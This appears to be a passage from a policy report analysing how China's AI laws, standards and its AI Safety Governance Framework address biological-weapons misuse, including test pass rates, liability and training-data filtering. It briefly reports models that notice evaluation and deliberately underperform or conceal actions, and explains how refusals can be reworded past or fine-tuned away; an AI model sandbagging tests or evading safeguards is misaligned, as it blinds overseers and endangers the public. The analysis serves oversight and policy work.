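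The law's older provisions are more useful. One requires network operators to stop the spread of prohibited information, keep records and report it. The amendment raised the maximum fine for failing to do so to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), slightly more than California's maximum for one violation. This duty applies to information that users publish, and it is unclear whether it also covers text that a model writes in a private chat. Article 9 of the Interim Measures helps close this gap by making AI providers responsible as producers of online content. A regulator could combine the two provisions, but none seems to have tried this in a biological case.

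### Ethics review

China's rules on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, apply to research, which the Interim Measures do not cover. Organisations that do ethically sensitive research in life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee, which can refuse to approve a project. In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a version specifically for AI.

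For most projects, the committee belongs to the organisation whose work it reviews. Outside experts must do a second review only for the riskiest activities, which the rules list in an annex. These include research on creating new species that could seriously affect human health or the environment, and the development of algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. A general-purpose model that is good at virology would probably need outside review because it could influence public opinion, but its skill in biology alone would not put it on the list. The reviewers could still ask about biology, but the rules specify no test and no level of uplift at which they must reject a project.

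### Who pays after an attack

If these rules fail and somebody releases a pathogen with a chatbot's help, the victims could sue the chatbot's provider. On September 7, China's Supreme People's Court dealt with such claims in general terms in *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), its first systematic guidance on AI disputes. A member of the court's judicial committee called it a "normative document" in People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026). The document guides judges in applying existing law and does not create new duties for companies.

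Under Article 3 of the guidance, a company is liable only if it was at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, explains that generative AI falls under this rule because it mainly outputs information and does not directly injure anyone. Self-driving cars can injure people directly, so they come under the stricter rules of product liability. Sun's distinction makes sense for defamation and most other disputes. It fits biology less well, because the information could contribute to thousands of deaths, although a person would have to act on it first.

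To decide whether a company was at fault, judges are supposed to weigh the potential risk and how far it could spread, the precautions the company took, what was technically possible, and how well the user could foresee and control the harm. This gives developers some reason to test for biological uplift, since a company that skipped such tests while its competitors ran them would have difficulty defending itself in court. According to Sun, if a company refuses without good reason to hand over data it controls, the court may presume that the victim's claim is true. This could help victims a great deal when the only proof is in chat logs and internal test results.

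The guidance on generative AI providers is less helpful to victims. Article 7 covers harm to reputation, privacy and similar rights, and makes a provider liable if it fails to act after the injured person notifies it. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained that providers cannot predict, review and block every infringing output in advance (钟, 2026, *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担*). Waiting for notice is reasonable for insults and false rumours, but the future victims of a pathogen do not know that a conversation is taking place and could complain only after the harm is done. Damages are also a weak deterrent against a very large disaster, since a company cannot pay more than it owns.

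### Three models outside the filing

The filing applies when a service opens to the mainland public. Three common ways of using a model avoid it, at least in part.

| Situation | Security assessment and filing | Other binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Used only inside a company | No | Ethics review; the Biosecurity Law's ban on assistance |
| Offered only to users abroad | No | The same |
| Weights published for download | Not for publication itself; yes for a covered public service | The same, with a possible exemption from civil liability |

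Article 2 of the Measures exempts models used only inside a company. Suppose a Beijing laboratory trains a model that can guide a novice through expert virology, and lets 2,000 employees use it while it prepares a weaker version for the public. The Measures do not require the laboratory to tell the CAC that the stronger model exists, restrict which employees can use it, or protect its weights to any particular standard. A dishonest employee or a thief could still misuse it. California's law has gaps, but it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

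Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a chatbot that a Chinese company offers in Brazil but keeps closed to users in China. If a foreign service reaches users in China without meeting Chinese rules, Article 20 has the CAC arrange technical measures against it, which usually means blocking. The Measures therefore protect the public in China and leave the protection of people elsewhere to their own governments. But a pathogen that someone made with the chatbot's help in Brazil could still spread to China.

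The Measures regulate services, and a developer that only releases a model's weights may not be providing one. If another company offers the model to the public in China, that company has to complete the filing or registration, but someone who runs it on their own computer does not. Many developers of open-weight models also offer their own chatbots, which they have to file. That filing covers the whole chatbot, including its blocked words and other filters, most of which do not come with the downloaded weights.

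The Supreme People's Court may have further reduced the legal risk of open publication. Its guidance lets judges excuse developers from liability if the developers provide "code modules" free and open source and publicly explain the modules' functions and security risks. According to 安 (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, the official commentary justifies a lighter duty of care because such developers earn nothing from the licence and generally have little control over what later users do. This is fair as a general principle, but for biological risk the lack of control is a reason for more care, since it is the main danger of open weights.

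It is uncertain how much protection the exemption gives. "Code modules" may not include weights, and judges are allowed but not required to grant the exemption. It also has a condition about explaining risks. The lawyer You Yunting checked the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, and found disclaimers but no account of the risks (虎嗅网's *最高法发布人工智能纠纷案件意见 开源AI软件责任豁免需满足功能与风险披露要求* (2026)). A developer could put such an account in the technical report instead. If courts required it to cover biology, developers would have a financial reason to run tests for biological risks and publish the results.

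### Politics and the use of the filing for biology

Several facts suggest that the filing exists mainly to control political speech. Services must file if they can influence public opinion, and Article 4 starts with subversion and the socialist system. In the official press Q&A on the Measures (*答记者问*), officials listed the problems of generative AI as false information, misuse of personal data, data security and bias, and did not mention weapons. The CAC's staff have spent years supervising online content, and a ministry of health or an army laboratory would have been a more natural choice to lead a scheme about pathogens.

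If this is right, China's mandatory filing is not necessarily a biological safeguard. A model could refuse every question about banned political subjects and pass the filing review, but still help a user with a toxin.

The counterargument is that officials can use the same procedure for any risk. Chinese regulators already have powers that American regulators lack, including the power to require a check before launch, demand technical information and suspend a service. They could cover biology without a new statute by adding questions about pathogens to the assessment and refusing a filing number to any company whose model answered them. The filing requirement has already expanded to new kinds of product, such as AI that runs on phones and chatbots that imitate human companions.

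Both arguments seem correct. The filing was not designed for biology, but it could become useful for it fairly soon. The harder problem is technical, because blocking words works for many political questions but would work poorly for biology. A company might try refusing any question that names a dangerous organism, but that would block legitimate questions from medical students and miss an attacker who describes an experiment without naming the organism. A useful test would have to measure what the model can do with its filters off, and the CAC would need biologists to write it. China has plenty of suitable scientists, but there is no public sign that they take part in filings.

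### The missing AI law

China still has no general AI law, as the Supreme People's Court acknowledged when it published its guidance in September. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but replaced it in the 2025 plan with a vaguer promise to work on legislation for AI's healthy development. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, called for faster work on the law, according to Merits & Tree. The authorities keep adding narrower rules, around 20 since June 2025 by China Daily's count.

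Only a law could fix some of the problems with the Interim Measures. It could set large fines, cover models that have not yet launched or that companies use internally, and attach conditions to publishing model weights. The government does not appear to have published an official draft, so it is too early to tell whether the law will do any of this or mention biological weapons.

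## China's national standards for generative AI

China's Interim Measures require a security assessment before a public AI service can complete its filing, but they do not specify what the company must test. TC260-003, from February 2024, and the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 1, 2025, specify what to test. Both list many risks and set exact pass rates, but neither requires a company to ask its model any questions about pathogens or weapons. The 2024 document mentioned biological weapons in one sentence, which companies could pass without acting on, and the 2025 standard omits that sentence.

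### From technical document to national standard

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) came out about six months after the Interim Measures took effect. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes the document as the benchmark for the security assessment in Article 17 of the Measures. In 2025, the Standardization Administration of China turned most of its requirements into a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025).

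The two texts share most of their content, and the numbers barely changed. They differ mainly in layout. The 2025 standard has fairly short requirements in its body and a long appendix "for reference" that explains how to check them. For nearly every requirement, the appendix gives an evaluation method, an expected result and a rule for deciding whether the company complies. The 2025 standard also adds rules on hidden backdoors in models and on models that run on phones and other devices.

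The drafting organisations for the 2025 standard included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. None of them specialises in biology or public health.

### The 31 risks

Both documents are based on the same list of 31 risks, in five categories. The last column of the table gives the minimum number of questions a company needs on each risk in its main set of test questions.

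| Category | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, terrorism, obscenity, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy | 20 |
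| Failures in services with higher safety needs | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine | 20 |

None of the 31 risks mentions biology or weapons. Four could cover biological misuse if read broadly: endangering national security, promoting terrorism, endangering another person's physical or mental health, and "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". The last is probably the best fit, because the Biosecurity Law bans helping anyone develop a biological weapon. A company could file questions about pathogens under any of the four, but neither document contains an instruction to do so.

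The weighting suggests that the drafters cared most about the first two categories, which cover 17 risks. These categories get more questions per risk than the others, and only they need their own keywords and their own questions for the model to refuse. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research which found that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. HRIC is a human rights group critical of the Chinese government, but the standard's own numbers support the finding.

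### Training data and keywords

Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or a commercial supplier, a company must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the company may not collect from that source. It repeats the check after collection and then filters everything it plans to use.

The appendix also sets pass rates for the filtered data. Staff must check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% of them must be clean. Software must check at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

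These checks do almost nothing about biological risk. "Illegal and unhealthy" refers mainly to the first 29 risks on the list, and a scientific paper about a dangerous virus normally involves none of them. A complete archive of virology journals would easily pass the same checks that a web forum with ethnic insults in 6% of its posts would fail. This is a missed opportunity, because removing the most dangerous papers from the training data is one of the few precautions that remain in place after people download a model's weights.

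A companion standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, covers training data in more detail. The authorities finalised it in April 2025. When the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the draft, it had not found a public copy of the full final text.

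Companies must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and update it every week. Each of the eight risks in the first category needs at least 200 keywords and each of the nine kinds of discrimination at least 100, for a minimum total of 2,500. The company chooses the rest and can include the names of pathogens and toxins, but does not have to.

### The three tests of the model's answers

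A company writes its own test questions and updates them every month. It then draws random samples from them for three tests:

| Test | Questions prepared | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the model's answers safe? | At least 2,000, on all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers show none of the 31 risks |
| Does it refuse what it should? | At least 500, on the first 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
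| Does it answer what it should? | At least 500, on subjects such as China's political system, culture, history and health | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The first test requires at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14, for a minimum of 1,130. A company can divide the remaining 870 of the 2,000 questions as it likes, so it has plenty of room to include biology if it wants to.

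Only the 90% rate is in the body of the 2025 standard. The two refusal rates are in the appendix, for reference, so a company could argue that it may use a different method. It would probably avoid doing so, because it would be arguing with the officials who decide on its filing.

The 90% rate in the first test applies to the model's own output, before any outside filter processes it, so a company cannot pass by adding a good word filter to a badly behaved model. However, the developer can still train the model to refuse, and a refusal normally counts as a safe answer. The test does not measure uplift, because a model that could guide a novice through expert virology but refuses to do so gets the same score as one that knows no virology.

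The third test is meant to stop companies from making their models refuse everything sensitive. It doesn't keep models from refusing biology questions either, because the required subjects include no natural science. A company could block every question that names a virus and lose few points, if any. The body of the standard does require a model to answer all questions that are not obviously extreme or aimed at getting illegal content, but the sampled questions would rarely show whether it answers a microbiology student's questions.

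### How a model could fail on biology and still pass

A model has to refuse at least 285 of 300 sampled questions (95%), so it may answer up to 15 that it should have refused.

For most companies, the 300 sampled questions may well include none about biology. Even if a careful company prepares 500 questions and uses all 20 of its national security questions to ask for help with biological weapons, a random sample of 300 will include 12 of those 20 on average. A model that answers all 12 and refuses the other 288 questions has a refusal rate of 96% and passes.

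The model would fail if the sample included 16 or more of the biology questions, which would happen only about one time in 20. If the company had written 15 or fewer biology questions, the model could not fail because of biology alone.

The first test is even more lenient, allowing 100 unsafe answers out of 1,000. If all 50 of a company's national security questions were about biological weapons, and the model gave a dangerous answer to every one that came up, it would still score at least 95% as long as its other answers were safe.

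An average over many risks makes sense when each bad answer does little harm. Occasional prejudiced remarks from a chatbot are a nuisance, and a regulator can reasonably ask for fewer of them instead of none. An average makes much less sense for weapons, because a few answers to one person could do more harm than thousands of prejudiced remarks. A determined user can also keep rewording a forbidden question. If each wording had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, 14 attempts would give the user a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one.

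TC260 could fix the averaging problem quite easily by adding biological weapons as a separate risk with its own pass rate. Adding a test of what the model can do with its refusals removed would be harder.

Officials ask unpublished questions during the filing, and some may already cover biology, but a company reading the standard would have no reason to expect questions about it.

### The sentence about biological weapons

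The general provisions of TC260-003 mentioned biological weapons. Providers were to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI, be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and focus on security risks, such as the use of generative AI to "write malware or create biological or chemical weapons".

The sentence was phrased as an instruction ("shall" in the English translation), but TC260 did not explain what paying attention would involve, and it set no test, threshold or minimum number of questions by which to judge compliance. More importantly, the sentence was in chapter 4, and the safety assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so companies did not have to report on it. Under this report's labels, the sentence was close to aspirational because it in effect only indicated what TC260 considered important, even though it named the party it addressed.

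GB/T 45654-2025 does not contain the sentence or anything like it. It has no chapter of general provisions, and the words "biological", "chemical" and "weapon" do not appear in it. The warnings about deception and self-copying no longer appear either.

The drafters may have removed the sentence because it did not suit the new format. The 2025 standard pairs its requirements with evaluation methods, and nobody had written a method for checking whether a company had focused on biological weapons. The drafters could have written one, or kept the sentence in the introduction, so removing it was still a choice. The removal probably made little practical difference to companies, which never had to prove that they had followed the sentence. It matters more as a signal to companies deciding whether to pay for biological testing.

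Officials still appear to be interested in the subject. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from the combination of AI and biology. TC260 now addresses such risks in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework.

### How the filing gives the standard force

In practice, the filing process makes GB/T 45654-2025 a requirement. The Standardization Administration of China states in the introduction that the standard supports filing and registration, and the scope clause offers it to regulators as a reference. Officials can therefore check a company's assessment against the standard's list.

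It is less clear how strictly officials apply each part. Under TC260-003, a company had to give a separate result for every provision, with evidence, and at least three people in positions of responsibility signed the report. But the company could use a different safeguard if it explained why the effect was the same, or report that it only partially met the requirements and include a plan for meeting the rest. Provisions with the word "should" did not affect the overall result. The 2025 appendix looks stricter because it allows only compliance or non-compliance for each item, apart from a few marked as optional.

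CSET, which also translated the final text of the Standardization Administration's standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers and how quickly they release new models. That doubt is reasonable for expensive rules, such as requiring consent for every piece of personal information in the training data. A rule that a model must refuse a set of questions about pathogens would be much easier to enforce, because officials could check compliance in an afternoon.

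However, the filing can only enforce what is in the standard. An official who wanted to reject a model over biological misuse would have to rely on one of the four broad risks, and the company could reply that its scores were above the pass rates.

New standards could change this without any new law. China had formulated nearly 200 key standards for the AI sector by August 2026, according to 闫's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reported that TC260's working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards in May.

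### The draft standard on grading AI applications

On July 15, 2026, TC260 published a draft national standard on how to classify AI applications by risk and assign each a security level. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) explains the method. A developer or operator first classifies an application by three things:

- where people use it, such as in finance or healthcare;
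- what it does, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling equipment;
- how capable and autonomous it is.

It then assigns one of five levels, from low to "extraordinarily major", based on how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. If several levels could apply, the strictest is used. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.

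China Briefing's account mentions neither biological weapons nor any other specific catastrophe. A biological attack could fall under the physical-world category, and its severity would justify the highest level. The rule that the strictest level applies would also help, since it could stop a company from averaging away one terrible but unlikely outcome, as the pass rates in GB/T 45654-2025 allow. The level would still depend on how the method combines likelihood with severity. If a very low likelihood lowers the level, a company could give a chatbot a low level by arguing that almost none of its users want to make a weapon.

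A more basic problem is that the draft grades applications, but the biological knowledge is in the underlying model. A homework helper and an assistant for an automated laboratory might run on the same model. The laboratory assistant would probably get a higher level because of where people use it and what it controls, but someone who wanted help with a failed experiment could ask the homework helper instead.

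The draft has no legal force while under consultation. If it becomes a recommended standard, like GB/T 45654, its force will depend on whether a regulator makes some permission conditional on the result. The CAC could, for example, require closer inspection of applications at the top two levels.

The timetable is uncertain. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on National Standard on Security* (2026) and China Briefing both give September 13, 2027 as the deadline for comments, and China Briefing calls the 14-month period unusually long. The year might be a mistake, because comment periods for Chinese drafts are commonly 60 days, and 60 days from July 15 is September 13, 2026. If so, the consultation is over and a final text could come much sooner.

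TC260 has graded AI risks before, in its September 2025 guidelines on classifying and responding to AI security incidents. AI Safety in China pointed out that these guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks.

### The industry ministry's benchmark

Two days before TC260 published its draft, a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will assess generative AI on six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will combine automated stress tests with human oversight and try to measure false statements, data leaks and the success of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

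None of the six dimensions is about weapons or catastrophic harm. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654-2025. The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which is building the benchmark, helped draft that standard. The benchmark therefore seems very likely to use the same list and have the same gap on biology.

Testing for ways around safeguards could still help reduce biological misuse. A method that gets a model to produce banned political content will often work on questions about pathogens too, so fixing the weakness gives some protection against both. But a benchmark can only show this if it includes biological questions.

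The benchmark is voluntary. Chen reports that the centre wants a standardised platform to help industry comply, but no permission is known to depend on a score. The ministry was one of the seven bodies that issued the Interim Measures, so the CAC might eventually accept the benchmark's results as evidence in a filing.

### Mandatory standards, adopted and planned

China does not seem to have a mandatory GB standard, in force or planned, on the biological misuse of AI. It has a mandatory biosafety standard for laboratories, GB 19489, but that covers rooms, equipment and working procedures.

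The mandatory standard in force for generative AI is GB 45438-2025, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content. *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, lists it as the only mandatory one among four generative AI standards that took effect in 2025. Labelling does not prevent a model from writing instructions for growing a pathogen.

A second standard is on its way, covering basic security requirements for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It is listed first among 29 mandatory standards that China's standards authority ordered work on in a June 2026 notice (国家标准委, 2026). TC260 has 18 months to produce it, so it is due around the end of 2027. The drafting organisations are China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national centre for responding to computer emergencies.

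The standard has a title and a deadline, but its text has apparently not been published yet. Related work suggests it will concentrate on other problems. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight new standards for agents and focuses mainly on near-term risks, such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems. The report also includes limits on how independently agents may act.

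Even so, a mandatory standard would probably cover biology most naturally through rules on AI agents. An agent could order synthetic DNA or run equipment in an automated laboratory. A rule requiring a person's approval first would be easier to write and check than a limit on how much a model may add to a user's ability to cause harm. The rule would not cover a chatbot that only gives advice.

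## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding, probably contains China's most detailed official account of AI and biological weapons. The standards committee TC260 published it in September 2024 and has released a new version every September since. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 name biological weapons and advise developers to keep weapons-related data out of training. Version 3.0, released on September 14, 2026, focuses more on AI agents.

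### Who writes the Framework, and what force it has

The CAC guides the drafting, although TC260's name is on the cover. For 3.0, TC260 worked with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a data and technology centre that belongs to the CAC, and various research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment article, list Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to 2.0. The text therefore reflects what the regulator wants and also, to some extent, what large companies were prepared to accept. (The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a separate document.)

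Version 1.0 has guidelines for four groups: model developers, service providers, users in key areas and general users. Since 2.0, TC260 has arranged the guidelines by stage, from research and development to everyday use. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, this should leave fewer gaps. The older arrangement made it easier to see what each group was supposed to do.

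All of the guidelines are voluntary. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told China's state broadcaster that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators can use it to judge a company (杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). He added that companies that follow it will earn more trust from customers.

The Framework's advice to developers is voluntary for now. Parts of it would become required in practice if officials judged filings against it, as they do with GB/T 45654-2025, but there is no known public case of them using the Framework this way. The Framework might also matter in court, because the Supreme People's Court has told judges to consider what precautions an AI company took. A victim's lawyer could point out that the company had ignored a precaution that TC260 had recommended since 2024.

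### Biological weapons in versions 1.0 and 2.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists the misuse of "dual-use items and technologies" (those with both civilian and military uses) among the real-world risks of AI. It gives the example of AI "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

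This describes uplift for novices, in wording very close to that of Biden's Executive Order 14110 from October 2023. The executive order defined dual-use foundation models partly by whether they made the same four steps easier for non-experts, and it listed the steps in the same sequence. The next example in both texts is the automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities against a wide range of targets. TC260 very probably borrowed from the executive order.

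Version 2.0 discusses the same weapons at greater length, in a passage on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to them. "Control" here means control over dangerous knowledge, which arms treaties and export licences also try to maintain. Version 2.0 covers the risk of AI systems escaping their operators separately.

Version 2.0, as China Daily quoted it, says developers train AI models on broad datasets that may include basic knowledge about these weapons. Some systems can also retrieve further documents. Without effective governance, the framework warns, extremists or terrorists could use such systems to get know-how, and even to design, make and use the weapons. This would undermine existing control regimes and increase the danger in every region.

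| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| How AI adds to the risk | It lowers the skill that a weapon requires | It gives access to knowledge, from training data and retrieval tools |
| Who might misuse it | Non-experts | Extremists and terrorists |
| What is at stake | National, economic and public health security | Existing control regimes, and peace and security in all regions |
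| Advice on training data | Exclude sensitive data on these weapons | The same |

Sheehan and Singer call the 2.0 passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. Version 2.0 explains better than 1.0 where a model's dangerous knowledge comes from, but it concentrates on access to know-how. Version 1.0 described the risk more usefully in one respect, because it referred to the skill a person needs, which is close to what an uplift study measures. Help with a failed experiment fits 1.0's wording better, since it may contain no secret or even unusual information.

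The change from non-experts to extremists and terrorists also has drawbacks. A company can sometimes tell from a conversation that a user is a beginner, but it will rarely learn the user's politics, and a person who wants to kill many people may not belong to any group. However, governments are used to cooperating on counterterrorism. The month TC260 published version 2.0, a Chinese representative at the UN Security Council urged major powers to cooperate against the misuse of AI by terrorist or criminal groups, according to AI Safety in China.

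#### What developers were supposed to do

To prevent misuse, version 1.0 recommends that companies limit a service to its intended purpose and remove features that people might abuse, in addition to excluding data. It also recommends that they get better at tracing the "end use" of their AI systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction.

The term "end use" comes from export controls, under which the seller of a machine tool may have to find out what the buyer will make with it. For a chatbot, tracing end use would presumably mean looking for suspicious patterns across all of a user's conversations, which could catch someone who splits a weapons project into innocent-looking questions. It would also address a gap in the Interim Measures, which do not require a provider to look for illegal activity. But a company can trace end use only while it runs the model itself, and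 tracing it means reading or scanning private conversations.

Version 2.0 added a five-level system for grading risks, similar to the one in the later draft standard on AI applications. According to SESEC, the grade depends partly on how widely people use an application. This could be a misleading measure of biological weapons risk, because one capable user is enough. A specialised research assistant with 500 users could be more dangerous than a homework helper with 50 million. The measure makes more sense for false information, which does more harm as it reaches more people.

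### What is new in version 3.0

Wen attributes the emphasis of 3.0 to models' shift since late 2025 from answering questions to carrying out tasks, with effects outside the computer. The section on application risks in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers AI agents first, then robots and other AI with a physical body, then cyberattacks. An appendix on managing the risks of agents is about three times as long as the one on grading.

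The passage on cyberattacks uses the reasoning that version 1.0 applied to biological weapons. According to the passage, AI greatly lowers the technical threshold, so an attacker can carry out a complex attack by giving instructions in ordinary language.

The official announcement and state media coverage of 3.0 quote no passage on biological weapons. They amount to a few short news items, so they leave open whether TC260 kept, changed or dropped the wording of 2.0. Officials were aware of the subject. On September 10, four days before 3.0 came out, AI Safety in China reported that the AI regulator had flagged risks from the combination of AI and biology.

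On September 15, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk that people might use AI to make biological weapons. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China takes all kinds of AI risk seriously and pointed to the new Framework, which he said updates the classification of risks and suggests ways to deal with them (第一财经's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026)). He did not mention biology, but his reply suggests that the government regards the Framework, which is advisory, as its main text on such risks.

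#### Catastrophic risk and open models

Some general provisions in version 3.0 apply to biology regardless of what the text says about weapons. Versions 1.0 and 3.0 both promise timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and people's rights, and 3.0 adds risks to human survival and development. Version 3.0 also includes an aspirational call for research on shared guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

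Another principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It follows, nearly word for word, a speech Xi gave at the 2026 World AI Conference, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Officials at the CAC can hardly ignore a phrase from Xi, so the principle probably has more political weight than a standards committee alone could give it. It is still too general for developers to work out which biological tests to run.

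Version 3.0 is more concrete than 2.0 about open-weight models. It warns that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can fix every copy once a fault is found. Sheehan and Singer found 2.0 disappointing on open models. Version 2.0 warned that such models would help criminals train "malicious models", but its only technical remedy was to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread between models.

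Version 3.0 also sets out prohibited acts in downloading and using open-source models, according to the interviewer in a fuller copy of the conversation with Wen (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). The framework is not binding, so these prohibitions carry no penalty of their own. If they apply to people who download a model, they would also do little to stop someone who runs it at home with malicious intent and is already breaking much more serious laws.

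#### Testing

Version 3.0 describes models that noticed they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better result. This risk could affect any test of biological skill. A model that did this on virology questions would look harmless, and its developer might release it with weak safeguards.

央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes two officials on testing. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators check again and carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needs regular professional testing of models' safeguards, as well as tests for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source components.

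Li's three layers would suit biology fairly well, because a company could not rely on its own easy questions if someone else might repeat the test. But neither official mentioned biology, and Wang's remark suggests the system is still incomplete.

### Keeping weapons data out of training

Versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the Framework both advise excluding sensitive data, in almost the same words. This advice is more specific than the American state laws, which let companies choose their own precautions. Excluding data is the only measure discussed so far that is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model rather than stop the model from sharing it.

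Version 1.0 does not define what counts as sensitive, so a developer first has to decide. Software then searches the training data for keywords such as the names of pathogens and laboratory techniques. This search also finds news reports and school lessons, so a second program scores each document found. That program is usually a small AI model trained on examples labelled by experts. The developer removes documents above a certain score and trains the general-purpose model on the rest. Finally, the developer should test whether that model lacks the knowledge or merely refuses to share it.

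#### The cost to legitimate biology

Filtering errors are unavoidable, and most of them affect harmless documents because dangerous ones are rare. In a hypothetical training set of 10 million biology documents, 10,000 would really help an attacker. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous documents and wrongly removes 2% of the harmless ones would remove 9,500 dangerous documents and about 200,000 harmless ones, or about 21 harmless documents for each dangerous one. It would also miss 500 dangerous documents, which may be enough for the model to learn a procedure that many papers repeat.

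If the definition of sensitive data covered only the records of old weapons programmes, excluding that data would do almost no harm to science, but it would leave in place most of the published research that an attacker could use. A broad definition would cover work on how viruses become more transmissible or escape immunity. Vaccine developers need this work, as do the public health officials who watch for dangerous changes in bird flu. A model trained without it would also be worse at recognising dangerous questions.

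However, filtering makes a model less useful mainly in a few fields. A model that knows little about enhancing viruses can still help with cancer, crop diseases and most of medicine. A developer could also train two versions and give the unfiltered one only to laboratories whose identity and work it has checked. This looks better than giving everyone the same filtered model, although the developer would have to protect the unfiltered version's weights from theft.

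#### How retrieval and fine-tuning can undo it

In retrieval, a system searches for documents relevant to a question and gives their text to the model, which answers from them. The model can use documents it never saw in training as long as it understands them, and a model with a good general knowledge of biology usually will. Someone can therefore restore much of what the filter removed by connecting the model to a library of papers.

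The passage on weapons in version 2.0 lists retrieval as part of the risk, but excluding dangerous material from training data does not address retrieval. A company that runs its own chatbot can also block dangerous documents from the search results. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, because users can connect the model to any documents they like.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. An attacker who has the weights could fine-tune the model on the papers that the developer left out.

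Exclusion is still useful because it is harder to undo than a refusal. A model that has learned to refuse still has the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning can bring it out. If the knowledge was never there, the attacker has to find the right papers, prepare them and pay for more training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on data with dual-use biology filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when it was in the text they were given, so the filter gave little protection against retrieval.

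Those results may not hold for the largest models, which are better at working out missing facts from related ones. The 300 million tokens used for retraining are also a tiny amount next to the trillions used to train such models, and a determined, well-funded group could retrain on far more. If just one such group published its retrained model, a beginner could download and use it without the skill to retrain one. Developers can also undo the exclusion by accident if they train a filtered model on answers from an unfiltered one.

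Excluding hazardous biological data from training is therefore most useful as a precaution for open-weight models, but it can't be the only one. For a model that stays on the company's own servers, monitoring users and filtering answers can prevent much of the same misuse while hindering science less. The Framework would be more useful if it distinguished between these two kinds of model, because many of China's leading developers publish their weights.

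### The arms control white paper of 2025

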